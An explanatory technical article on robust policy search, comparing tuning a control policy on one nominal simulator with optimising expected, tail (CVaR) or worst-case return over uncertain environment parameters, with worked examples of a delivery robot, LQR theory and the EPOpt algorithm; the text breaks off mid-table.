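# Optimising expected return over uncertain environment parameters: how robust policy search differs from tuning on a single nominal simulator

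## Background: policies, simulators and parameters nobody knows exactly

Robust policy search is the search for a control rule that works well even when some facts about the machine or its surroundings are uncertain. Engineers usually search in a simulator, a computer program that calculates how the machine would behave under a given rule. They must give the simulator a number for every physical quantity it models, such as the friction of the ground, the mass of each part or the lag between a command and the motor's response, and nobody has exact values for all of these. An engineer can enter a best guess for each quantity and look for the rule that scores highest with those values, or assign probabilities to a range of plausible values and look for the rule with the highest average score across them. The second method takes more computing and requires the engineer to judge the probabilities.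 Whether it is worth the extra work depends mostly on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### A delivery robot on an uncertain floor

For example, a robot might carry parcels across an unheated loading hall where the floor is dry on some days and icy on others, with no sensor to tell which. Its speed is the only thing left to decide. A fast robot delivers sooner, but on ice it may slide into a wall. Delivery robots are already in service, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) shows one made by Starship among the autonomous machines now at work.

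The robot's *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current robotics, a policy's adjustable parameters are usually the weights of a neural network. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained such a network for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The network takes in 48 numbers, including velocities, joint positions and the user's command, and outputs 12 target joint positions. The delivery robot's policy is much simpler. It doesn't use the sensors and has only one parameter, the speed, so choosing a policy means choosing a speed.

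An *episode* is one complete run of the task. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a guide to modelling reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), defines it as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that begins in an initial state and ends at a terminal state or a step limit. The delivery robot's episode begins when it leaves the depot and ends when it hands over the parcel, crashes or runs out of time. The *reward* is the number the robot receives immediately after each action. A designer might set a small penalty for every second on the road, a positive reward for a completed delivery and a large penalty for a crash.

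The *return* is the total reward over the episode. Many papers discount later rewards and add up r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), a study of learned control for skid-steer loaders, points out that discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. A delivery is short, so the plain sum is enough. The designer decides how large the crash penalty is relative to a saved second, and this choice affects every later calculation. If the penalty is too small, the policy with the best average return will crash too often.

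Learning the speed on the real floor would mean crashing real robots, and physical trials are also slow. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) give the example of RT-1, a robot-learning project that needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstration episodes. In simulation, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz ran 4,096 copies of their environment at once on one graphics card and finished training in about three hours.

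### Environment parameters and the two objectives

The state of the floor is an *environment parameter*, written θ. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "environment variables" for features that the agent cannot observe in the physical setting but that an engineer can control in the simulator. Its example is a six-legged robot whose legs may be in any condition from fully working to broken off. In general, θ is a list of numbers, and a setting of θ gives a value to every entry.

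The simulator is useful because an engineer can set θ to the friction of ice and test a delivery in any season. The robot, however, cannot see θ. If it could, its policy could prescribe one speed for ice and another for dry floor, and most of the difficulty would vanish. "Unseen" here means only that the robot has no direct reading of θ. The parameter may still leave traces, such as a wheel that spins faster than the robot moves, and a policy with memory could use them.

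Terms and notation vary across this literature. Statisticians call the environment parameters environmental or noise variables. Many machine-learning papers use θ for the policy's weights and another letter, often ξ, for the physics. Here θ always means the environment parameters and π the policy.

The simulator is a function f(π, θ) that gives the return of policy π in one episode when the environment parameters equal θ. If the simulator also contains chance events, f(π, θ) is the average return over many episodes at the same θ.

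A *nominal simulator* fixes θ at one best guess, θ̂. The guess may come from physical principles or from *system identification*, which means estimating a system's parameters from measurements of its behaviour. The engineer then solves

π_nominal = the policy that maximises f(π, θ̂).

Control engineers use the term *certainty equivalence* for designing a controller as if the parameter estimates were exact. The practice is old and often sensible, but it can go wrong on hardware. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) starts from the observation that controllers designed on nominal models often degrade on machines such as car powertrains, where gears have play and parameters vary.

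The alternative needs a *target distribution*, p(θ), which assigns probabilities to the values θ may take in deployment. For the loading hall it is a single number, the probability of ice, which might come from weather records or from somebody who works there. The *expected return* of a speed is then

J(π) = p(dry) · f(π, dry) + p(icy) · f(π, icy),

and for parameters that vary continuously, such as mass or friction, an integral replaces the sum:

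J(π) = ∫ f(π, θ) p(θ) dθ.

The engineer looks for the policy that maximises J(π). The result is still one policy, and the robot drives at the same speed on both floors because it cannot tell them apart.

This average covers only the errors that some setting of θ can represent. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists effects that simulators of the time left out, including parts that bend, wear and tear, and fluid flow. If the hall has a drain cover that catches wheels and the simulator doesn't include it, no distribution over friction will add it. Such omissions contribute to the *reality gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real system, and they affect both objectives.

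### Choosing a policy from its scores

The engineer can run the simulator but usually cannot write f as a formula or solve for its maximum. One response is *black-box optimisation*, which scores policies by running them in the simulator and uses the scores so far to choose the next policy to try. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes policy search in these terms, as directly maximising expected return over the policy's parameters, often without requiring the policy or the objective to be differentiable. Some methods keep a population of candidate policies and improve it by selection, recombination and mutation. Others fit a statistical model to the scores and use it to choose the next trial. The survey adds that plain random search has sometimes proved competitive. The main alternative, policy gradient methods, estimates from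 sampled episodes how a small change in each parameter would alter the return, and it dominates the training of large neural networks.

Black-box optimisation on a nominal simulator is almost trivial for the delivery robot. The engineer tries a dozen speeds on a simulated dry floor and keeps the best one.

Averaging complicates this because each simulator run gives f(π, θ) for a single θ, not J(π). To score one speed exactly, the engineer has to simulate it on both the dry and icy floors and weight the results, which doubles the work. Realistic problems can require far more computation. Williams, Santner and Notz (2000), in *Sequential Design of Computer Experiments to Minimize Integrated Response Functions*, discuss a hip implant whose geometry the designer chooses without knowing the patient's bone properties or level of activity. The study behind the example reduced those unknowns to twelve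 combinations. Each simulator run took five to ten hours, so computing the average score of a single implant shape could take five days.

### Recurring chance and ignorance of a fixed fact

Suppose that, besides the ice, wind blows in through the hall's open doors, and the engineer is unsure of the robot's mass because the supplier changed the battery. The gusts differ on every trip, while the mass stays the same.

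Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatory* (or aleatoric) and the second *epistemic*. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Repeated flips narrow down the bias but don't make the next flip less random. Similarly, the engineer can weigh the robot to find its mass, but tomorrow's gust remains uncertain even with a year of wind records.

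Simulation code often handles uncertain parameters separately from recurring disturbances. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear systems in which the next state depends on the current state and action through matrices determined by θ, plus a disturbance wₜ. The disturbance is new at every time step, while θ stays fixed. Yonezawa and colleagues likewise draw their physical parameters at the start of each training episode and hold them fixed until it ends. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz include both kinds of variation in training. They varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1, scaled the masses of the robot's links by factors between 0.8 and 1.3, and gave the simulated body a random shove every 10 to 15 seconds. The mass range represents uncertainty about one particular robot, while the shoves represent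 disturbances that will keep occurring.

Both kinds can nevertheless enter the same p(θ). *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016), the conference paper behind their later article, explicitly allows this. Its environment variables are primarily things the environment determines at random, but some "may just be simulator parameters whose correct fixed setting is not known with certainty". This works because a policy's expected return in one episode depends only on how probable each setting is. For example, a floor might freeze afresh on a random fraction p of days, or it might be in one permanent state that the engineer believes to be icy with probability p. Each speed has the same J(π) in both cases, so the best speed is also the same.

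That step assumes that a degree of belief can stand in for a frequency, and some engineers object to this. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, argue that engineers should not report a failure probability as a single number when knowledge is incomplete. They prefer descriptions that make the lack of knowledge explicit, such as upper and lower bounds on the probability distribution. They also observe that practical calculations still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, sometimes unintentionally.

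The difference shows once the robot makes more than one trip. Let Δ be the gap between a speed's return on dry floor and its return on ice, and let the robot make N deliveries. If every delivery meets a fresh, independent floor, the average return per delivery scatters around J(π) with standard deviation

Δ √(p(1 − p) / N),

which shrinks towards zero as the trips add up. Bad days and good days cancel. If the floor has one permanent state, the standard deviation is

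Δ √(p(1 − p))

for any N. Every delivery goes well or every delivery goes badly, and the long-run average equals f(π, dry) or f(π, icy), never the J(π) in between. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn of exactly this: epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and a model that mislabels it may miss the dependence. A company with a hundred robots in that hall holds one bet a hundred times over. It may reasonably care about the bad case more than the average does.

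Unknown parameters that stay fixed, such as a mass, also differ from recurring random disturbances because their values can be learned. An engineer can measure a mass with a scale before deployment, or the policy can estimate it during the episode. The robot can't learn tomorrow's gust of wind in advance, so it can only leave a safety margin.

The ice belongs partly to both kinds, depending on the time scale of the decision. Over a winter it comes and goes with the weather, so for the operator it is recurring chance. Within a single delivery it is fixed, and the first wheel slip is evidence about it.

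### Where the idea comes from and where it is in use

Statisticians, control engineers and roboticists each developed their own methods for optimising average performance over uncertain parameters. The hip-implant work comes from the statistical design of computer experiments. Williams and colleagues separated "control" variables, which the designer sets, from "environmental" variables, which follow a distribution, and minimised the mean response over the latter. Paul and colleagues studied nearly the same problem for a policy instead of an implant, and used the 2000 method as a baseline. In control theory, Vidyasagar (2001), in *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory*, argued for judging a controller by its average performance over a family of possible systems, because worst-case objectives usually lead to rather conservative designs. Fujinami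 and colleagues trace today's practice back to this work, which was also called "stochastic" or "average" robust control. Roboticists call the practice *domain randomisation*, training in a simulator whose parameters are redrawn from a distribution, and usually cite the 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues for it. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector, rather than a control policy, on simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, and the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. According to He and Xu, the extension from images to dynamics came in 2018, though Tobin and colleagues cite earlier work that randomised friction and delays to train a robot to pivot a tool in its gripper. *Physical AI* (2026) defines domain randomisation as maximising expected return, averaged over a distribution of simulator parameters. This objective is J(π)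 whenever the training distribution equals the target distribution.

*FADA* (2026), a paper on adapting humanoid controllers, describes the method as standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control. Yonezawa and colleagues, who apply it to a powertrain, also list applications to drones, underwater vehicles and overhead cranes. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports reliable transfer to a physical robot after training with varied masses, part lengths, friction and slopes. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to software agents that call external tools, replacing sensor noise and imperfect motors with noisy text and temporary server errors.

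## One nominal setting or an average over many

Maximising f(π, θ̂), the return at one best guess, often leads to nearly the same policy as maximising J(π), the average return over p(θ), but not for the delivery robot.

### Three speeds on two floors

Suppose the floor is dry with probability 0.98 and icy with probability 0.02, and the engineer has simulated three speeds on both.

| Speed | Return on dry floor | Return on ice | Average return |
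|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −5,000 | −2 |
| Moderate | 90 | −200 | 84.2 |
| Cautious | 60 | 50 | 59.8 |

The best single guess is a dry floor, where the fast speed has the highest return. But its average return over both floors is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−5,000) = −2, slightly worse than leaving the robot in the depot for a return of 0. The moderate speed averages 88.2 − 4 = 84.2, so an engineer who maximises J(π) chooses it. An engineer who cared only about the worse floor would choose the cautious speed.

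The guess that the floor is dry is right on 49 days out of 50, more often than any other single guess would be. But a simulator fixed on a dry floor includes the 10 points that speed gains there and omits the 4,800 points that speed loses on ice.

The engineer doesn't need an exact probability of ice, p, to choose. Fast and moderate break even when 10(1 − p) = 4,800p, which gives p ≈ 0.0021, or about one day in 480. Moderate then stays ahead until p reaches about 0.107, where cautious overtakes it. A rough estimate that the floor freezes between 1% and 5% of the time is therefore enough to choose moderate.

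### Average conditions and average returns

Running the simulator once, at the average value of the parameter, can overestimate a policy's expected return. Say the friction coefficient is 0.6 on the dry floor and 0.1 on ice, with an average of 0.59. The hall's floor never has that coefficient, which is nearly the same as the dry floor's. The fast speed would score about 100 at that value, 102 points above its true average.

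For a single parameter with mean θ̄ and a small variance σ², a second-order expansion gives the size of the error:

J(π) ≈ f(π, θ̄) + ½ f″(π, θ̄) σ²,

where f″ is the second derivative of the return with respect to θ. The first-order term vanishes because deviations above and below the mean cancel. If the return is a straight line in θ, the shortcut is exact. If the return curves downwards, so that a bad draw costs more than an equally good draw gains, the average return lies below the return at the average. A crash is more like a cliff than a curve, and there the expansion is no use, but the direction of the error is the same.

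A wrong score does not always lead to the wrong choice of policy. If ice lowered every speed's dry-floor return by 500 points, each average would fall by 10 and fast would still have the highest. The choice changes only when uncertainty lowers some policies' returns more than others'.

A one-step control problem shows both outcomes. A machine is at a distance x from its target, the engineer picks a command u, and the next distance is ax + bu. The cost is the square of that distance. If only a is uncertain, with mean ā and variance σₐ², the expected cost is

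(āx + bu)² + σₐ²x².

The second term doesn't contain u. Uncertainty about a makes the result worse, but the best command is the same as if a were exactly ā. If only b is uncertain, with mean b̄ and variance σ_b², the expected cost is

(ax + b̄u)² + σ_b²u²,

and the best command is u = −ab̄x / (b̄² + σ_b²). Designing as if b were exactly b̄ gives −ax / b̄, which is always larger in size. With b̄ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the engineer who averages pushes only 80% as hard, because a stronger push also magnifies the unknown part of its effect.

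Certainty equivalence is thus optimal in some problems. If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and random disturbances only add to the state, then by a classical theorem the best controller is the one designed by ignoring the disturbances. The theorem doesn't extend to uncertain coefficients such as b.

The same arithmetic applies in finance. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) study trading policies trained in simulators and call a simulator fixed at an estimate "plug-in". In one example, an investor with risk aversion λ buys an asset whose returns are normally distributed with mean x and variance σ². If x is known to be x̄, the best position is x̄ / (λσ²). If x is uncertain, with mean x̄ and variance τ², the best opening position shrinks to x̄ / (λ(σ² + τ²)). An investor who treats the estimate as exact therefore opens with a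 position 1 + τ²/σ² times the best one.

### When one setting is enough

That factor is close to 1 when τ² is small. This is the simplest case for a nominal simulator, because the engineer knows the parameter precisely enough that the remaining error barely matters. The precision needed depends on the problem. For example, a 5% error may matter in a friction value near the point where the wheels slip but not in the robot's mass.

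The other favourable case is a parameter that barely affects which policy is best. If one policy has the highest return at every plausible θ, it also has the highest average under any p(θ), so the engineer can ignore the distribution. Mueller and colleagues likewise warn that a plug-in policy becomes over-specialised when the best policy is sensitive to the parameter.

Before computing a full average, an engineer can check whether one nominal setting is enough by tuning a policy at the best guess and scoring it at several other plausible settings. If its return is close to the best achievable at each of them, the nominal policy is good enough. The check has to compare returns rather than policy parameters, because two controllers can differ by only a few hundredths in one parameter while only one of them keeps the machine under control. It also misses any bad setting that the engineer didn't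 think to try.

### A robot arm with unknown joint friction

Paul and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated robot arm whose tip should stop as close as possible to a target. The policy consists of three torques, one per joint, each between 0 and 1. The unknown θ, between 0.5 and 1, represents the friction or rigidity of the joints, and a joint that receives torque π ends up at the angle π/θ. A joint that turns past an angle of 1 breaks, which incurs a large penalty.

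Overestimating θ is therefore worse than underestimating it. Suppose the engineer believes that θ = 0.8 and wants an angle of 0.95, so she applies a torque of 0.76. If the true value is 0.9, the joint stops at 0.84, somewhat short of the target. If the true value is 0.75, the joint passes 1 and breaks.

To imitate learning from limited trials, Paul and colleagues drew θ from a uniform distribution, ran a baseline policy and added noise to its returns. From the noisy returns they computed a posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. The baseline aimed at a different target, so only knowledge about θ could carry over to the new task. They tuned one policy to the most probable θ. They optimised a second over 50 samples from the posterior, using a search algorithm that chooses which θ to simulate next, and a third using the same algorithm but with θ picked at random. They scored all three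 on 1,000 draws from a finer approximation of the posterior.

| Policy | Average cost | Runs costing under 20 | Runs costing 20 to 70 | Runs costing 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the most probable θ | 28.76 | 67.1% | 28.7% | 4.2% |
| Optimised over the posterior | 19.82 | 61.3% | 38.5% | 0.2% |
| Optimised over the posterior, θ picked at random | 25.95 | 0% | 94.5% | 5.5% |

Optimising over the posterior cut the average cost by 31%. The policy tuned to the most probable value had more runs in the lowest-cost band, but its average cost was higher because it failed about twenty times as often. As in the delivery robot example, optimising over the posterior gives slightly worse ordinary runs in exchange for far fewer failures.

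Choosing the average as the objective doesn't help much if the search rarely simulates the settings that matter. The policy in the third row was optimised for the average, but it captured less than a third of the saving and had more severe failures than the policy tuned to a single value.

The test favours averaging because the scoring draws came from the same posterior that the winning policy had trained on. A policy that truly maximised the average return over those draws would have to win. The experiment shows the size and source of the winning margin when the posterior is sound, but not what happens when the posterior is badly wrong. The "physical" trials were also simulated.

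### The case for trusting the estimate

Control theorists have worked out the comparison most fully for *linear quadratic* problems. The state x, such as a list of positions and speeds, changes from one step to the next according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise,

and the engineer pays xᵀQx for being away from the target plus uᵀRu for effort, averaged over an endless run. The policy is u = Kx, where the matrix K is called the gain. Here θ consists of the unknown entries of A and B. Since these papers minimise cost instead of maximising return, write C(K, θ) for the long-run cost of gain K on system θ. If K lets the state grow without limit, that cost is infinite. When A and B are known, engineers can compute the best gain by solving a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation.

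Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that putting estimates of A and B into that equation and ignoring their errors adds a cost of order ε², provided the errors are at most ε and ε is small enough. A parameter error of size ε shifts the gain by an amount proportional to ε, and because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises the cost only in proportion to its square. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√N with N experiments, so the extra cost shrinks like 1/N. The best earlier guarantee, for a controller designed to withstand model error, was of order ε, or 1/√N.

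So an engineer with good data can do better by ignoring the remaining uncertainty than by using that robust design. But this holds only when ε is small enough, and Mania and colleagues point out that their guarantee ensures stability only at a much smaller ε than the robust one does. They conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

### Three design rules for the same data

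Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, put averaging into this comparison. Their engineer runs N experiments with random commands and fits θ̂ by least squares. The data also yield an ellipsoid G around θ̂ that contains the true θ with high probability and shrinks as experiments accumulate. The engineer then applies one of three rules:

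- Certainty equivalence chooses the K that minimises C(K, θ̂).
- Domain randomisation chooses the K that minimises the mean of C(K, θ), with θ drawn uniformly from G.
- Robust control chooses the K whose largest shortfall over G is smallest, where the shortfall at θ is C(K, θ) minus the lowest cost that any gain could achieve at θ.

Robust control more often minimises the worst cost itself. Fujinami and colleagues used the shortfall because it simplifies the analysis.

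A system with one state shows what can go wrong with little data. The true system is xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ + noise, so without control the state grows by 5% per step. The cost function penalises control effort heavily, with Q = 1 and R = 1,000, and only the coefficient 1.05 is unknown. Suppose it is estimated as 1.01, an error of less than 4%. The certainty-equivalent gain is then −0.0424. On the estimated system, this gain multiplies the state by 1.01 − 0.0424 = 0.9676 at each step, so the state stays bounded. On the true system, the factor is 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the state doubles roughly every 92 steps and the long-run cost is infinite.

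Either of the other rules avoids this if it accounts for the true value. Robust control over any set that contains 1.05 and lies between 0.3 and 1.8 must pick a stabilising gain, because such a gain exists and any other gain has an infinite worst case. The average is also infinite for any gain that fails on a set of systems with positive probability.

That protection raises the cost when the single estimate is correct. With two equally likely values, 0.97 and 1.05, in place of that estimate, the mean is still 1.01. The long-run cost of gain k on coefficient a is (1 + 1,000k²) / (1 − (a + k)²), and its average over the two values is lowest at k ≈ −0.091, more than twice the certainty-equivalent gain. If the true coefficient is 1.05, the cost with this gain is about 116, against 112 for the best possible gain, while the certainty-equivalent gain leads to an unbounded loss. If the true coefficient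 is 1.01, the cost is about 60 instead of 44, an increase of over a third.

That gain is closer to the best one for 1.05 (about −0.106) than to the best one for 0.97 (about −0.013). Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, derive an update rule that helps to explain why. It computes each new gain from all the sampled systems together and weights them by how widely their states spread under the current gain, so systems that the controller barely stabilises count for more. Uncertainty about a had no effect on the best command in the one-step problem, but it matters a great deal over a long run because the same error multiplies the state at every step.

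### Rates and burn-in times

Fujinami and colleagues then bound the excess cost of each rule, meaning its cost on the true system minus the lowest cost possible there. They compare the rules by how fast the bound falls as N grows and by how large N must be before the bound applies, which they call the burn-in time.

| Rule | Main term of the excess cost | Burn-in time grows with | Works with simple gradient methods |
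|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ | Yes |
| Robust control | d·‖H·FI⁻¹‖ / N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² | No |
| Domain randomisation | tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ · τ¹⁶ | Yes |

The main terms leave out constant factors, and the burn-in column leaves out factors common to all three rules. FI is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter. H measures how much an error in each parameter raises the cost of the resulting controller. Their combination is large when the experiments reveal little about the parameters that control depends on. The number of unknown parameters is d. P is the solution of the Riccati equation, which is large for systems with a high control cost, and τ is the larger of 1 and the size of B. The exponent 16 is from the paper's proof, though one sentence in its text gives 12.

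Certainty equivalence and domain randomisation share the main term tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N, which earlier work had shown no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. With ample data, tuning to the estimate is therefore as efficient as averaging. Averaging matches tuning only because its training distribution narrows as N grows. The bound includes a penalty for the distribution's spread, and this penalty would never shrink if the width were fixed. A uniform distribution over G has a variance that falls like 1/N, as fast as the squared estimation error. Zero width would remove the penalty, but that is certainty equivalence, which gives no protection when data are scarce. Fujinami and colleagues therefore chose the widest distribution that preserves the rate.

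Robust control has a larger main term. The trace sums the contributions of all directions in parameter space, while d times the norm counts every direction as if it contributed as much as the largest. With two unknowns that contribute 9 and 1, the trace is 10 and d times the norm is 18. This bound still improves on the older analysis, in which the excess cost of robust control fell only as 1/√N.

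In exchange, robust control can have a much shorter burn-in. Let r be how far an uncertainty set can extend from the true system while some certainty-equivalent gain, designed for one member of the set, still stabilises all the others. For the one-state system, a general-purpose theorem guarantees only r = 2 × 10⁻¹³. Fujinami and colleagues show by direct calculation that r = 0.75 works, because a gain designed for the largest coefficient in the set stabilises the rest. This reduces 1/r² from about 10²⁵ to less than 2.

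The burn-in column is not a guide to how many experiments to run. For the same one-state system, ‖P‖ is about 112 and ‖P‖¹⁰ exceeds 10²⁰. The conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but Fujinami and colleagues stress that they aren't necessary.

### What the experiments add to the proofs

Fujinami and colleagues tested all three rules on a system with three states and three commands. At each step, each state is multiplied by 1.01 and slightly affects its neighbours. They estimated A and B from varying amounts of data, repeated each test with 500 random seeds, and compared medians and quartiles of the excess cost. Domain randomisation and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. With more data, domain randomisation converged faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence.

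This system suits the cautious methods. As in the one-state example, the objective weights effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation, so the optimal gain for any estimated model barely stabilises that model and leaves little room for error. The early advantage would probably be smaller on a system with a wider margin.

A second experiment used a nonlinear system, a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. The controller repeatedly planned a short way ahead, minimising either the cost on the estimated pendulum or the average cost over 15 pendulums sampled around the estimate. Over 100 seeds, the averaging version did better with little data, and the two improved at the same rate as data accumulated. The experiment didn't include robust control.

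Only part of this pattern has been proved. The theorems show that domain randomisation reaches the best possible rate with enough data, and that robust control can succeed with less data than the certainty-equivalence bound requires. Only the experiments support the early advantage of domain randomisation over certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation has the longest proved burn-in time of the three methods, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that a gain chosen for its average performance over a wide set does well on most of the set but very badly near the true system. They also only conjecture that robust control is inherently slower, since their table compares upper bounds and a sharper analysis might close the gap.

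Their method for computing the averaged gain also lacked a proof at first. It samples systems from G and follows the gradient of their total cost, skipping any system that the current gain fails to stabilise. A second paper by much the same team, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), proves that gradient descent on the average over a fixed sample reaches the best gain, provided the sampled systems are similar enough. This condition is very strict, since the coefficients of the one-state system may differ by only about 10⁻¹⁷. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) objects that this line of work optimises a surrogate cost instead of the true average, which limits how much parallel computing it can exploit.

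Averaging also needs at least one policy that can cope with every system in the average. In their 2026 paper on policies with memory, Fujinami and colleagues give the example of two systems, one that multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step and one that multiplies it by −1.1. No single gain stabilises both, so every gain has an infinite average cost and the averaged problem has no useful answer among such policies. A policy that also uses the previous state can stabilise both.

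All these rates assume that some value of θ describes the real system exactly, which is rarely true for robots. Fujinami and colleagues regard tolerance of wrong models as a key reason for domain randomisation's success in robotics, but their theorems don't cover it.

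## Average, tail or worst case

The moderate speed has the best average return in the loading hall, 84.2, but on one day in fifty its return is −200. A company that cannot tolerate such a day might instead maximise the lowest return over a set of plausible floors, or the average return over the worst part of the distribution. Both objectives use the same simulator f(π, θ) and differ from J(π) only in how they combine its outputs.

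### Three objectives in the loading hall

A *worst-case objective* replaces the distribution p(θ) with a set Θ of parameter values. The engineer looks for the policy that maximises

min f(π, θ) over all θ in Θ.

If the set includes both dry and icy floors, optimising for the worst case gives the cautious speed, however unlikely ice is.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. The engineer ranks the cases by return and averages the worst fraction α. For the moderate speed, the worst 10% of days consists of the 2% with ice and another 8% with a dry floor, so its CVaR is (0.02 × (−200) + 0.08 × 90) / 0.10 = 32.

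| Speed | Average over all days | Worst 20% | Worst 10% | Worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −2 | −410 | −920 | −5,000 |
| Moderate | 84.2 | 61 | 32 | −200 |
| Cautious | 59.8 | 59 | 58 | 50 |

Moderate is best over the worst 20% and cautious over the worst 10%. The choice flips at α ≈ 18.7%.

This threshold follows from the earlier finding that cautious has the better average once the floor is icy more than 10.7% of the time. Keeping only the worst fraction α raises the weight of ice from 0.02 to 0.02/α, which reaches 10.7% when α is 18.7%. CVaR over the worst 10% is therefore the ordinary average return for a hall whose floor is icy one day in five. More generally, CVaR over the worst fraction α is the lowest average return under any distribution that makes no setting more than 1/α times as probable as p(θ) does, so the choice of α determines how far the probability of bad cases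 is exaggerated.

An equivalent formula makes CVaR easier to optimise. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H2/H∞ control under stochastic requirements*, take it from finance, where it applies to losses. For returns it becomes

CVaR(π) = max over y of { y − E[max(y − f(π, θ), 0)] / α }.

The best y is the return that separates the worst fraction α of cases from the rest. For the moderate speed at α = 10%, y = 90 gives 90 − 0.02 × 290 / 0.10 = 32, as before. An optimiser can search for y and the policy together, without ranking the cases first.

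### What the average already includes

An average counts each catastrophe in proportion to its probability and its stated penalty. If both numbers are right, and the points measure what the company cares about, the average is the correct basis for the decision. Choosing the cautious policy instead lowers the average return by 24.4 points per delivery.

The choice between the moderate and cautious speeds depends on both the probability of ice and the return on it. With ice on 2% of days, the moderate speed's return on ice could fall from −200 to about −1,420 before the cautious speed had the higher expected return. With ice on 5% of days, it could fall only to −520. An engineer who has underestimated both the probability of a crash and its cost can easily choose the wrong speed.

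Distrust of these inputs is therefore one reason to give the tail extra weight. Another is that many robots may share the same unknown floor, so their losses don't average out. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) adds that averaging can be unacceptable when safety or regulation requires good performance in conditions that count little towards the average and that engineers cannot test sufficiently.

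Unlike the average and tail objectives, the worst-case objective needs no probabilities. But the engineer must still decide what belongs in Θ, and one extreme member can determine the result. Suppose that the hall might flood and that a flood would mean a loss of 10,000 points at any speed. All three speeds then have the same lowest return, so the objective ranks them equally. Minimising the largest shortfall from the best speed for each floor avoids this problem, because every speed does equally well in a flood. The largest shortfall is 40 points for cautious, 250 for moderate and 5,050 for fast, so cautious is again the best choice.

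### Training on the worst tenth of episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, built a training algorithm around CVaR. Their fraction ε is the α used above. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 240 settings of θ from the training distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the 240 simulators.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, 24 episodes remain.
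4. Use only those episodes to update the neural network with one step of a policy gradient method.

With ε = 1 the algorithm keeps every episode and maximises the ordinary average. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because an untrained policy's worst episodes contain few examples of success to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds and the smaller value for the next 100. They also found it essential to compare each return with a baseline, a prediction of the usual return. Without it, performance fell quickly once ε dropped below 1.

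The procedure only approximates CVaR over θ. It ranks single episodes, and an episode can go badly because of an unlucky start rather than a difficult setting. It also cannot learn from a rare setting that it never samples.

A second loop corrects the distribution over θ. The engineer runs the trained policy on the target machine and records how the state changes. The engineer then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the settings of θ that make those changes likely, and resumes training with the updated distribution.

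The main test used a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot with three joints that earns reward for moving forward without falling. Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained three policies by ordinary policy search, with the torso mass fixed at 3, 6 or 9. None worked across the whole range, and even a slight change from the training mass made the hopper fall. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on masses centred on 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, succeeded at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance.

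A harder test varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns for several values of ε and for a policy tuned to a single model.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 (average) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
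| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
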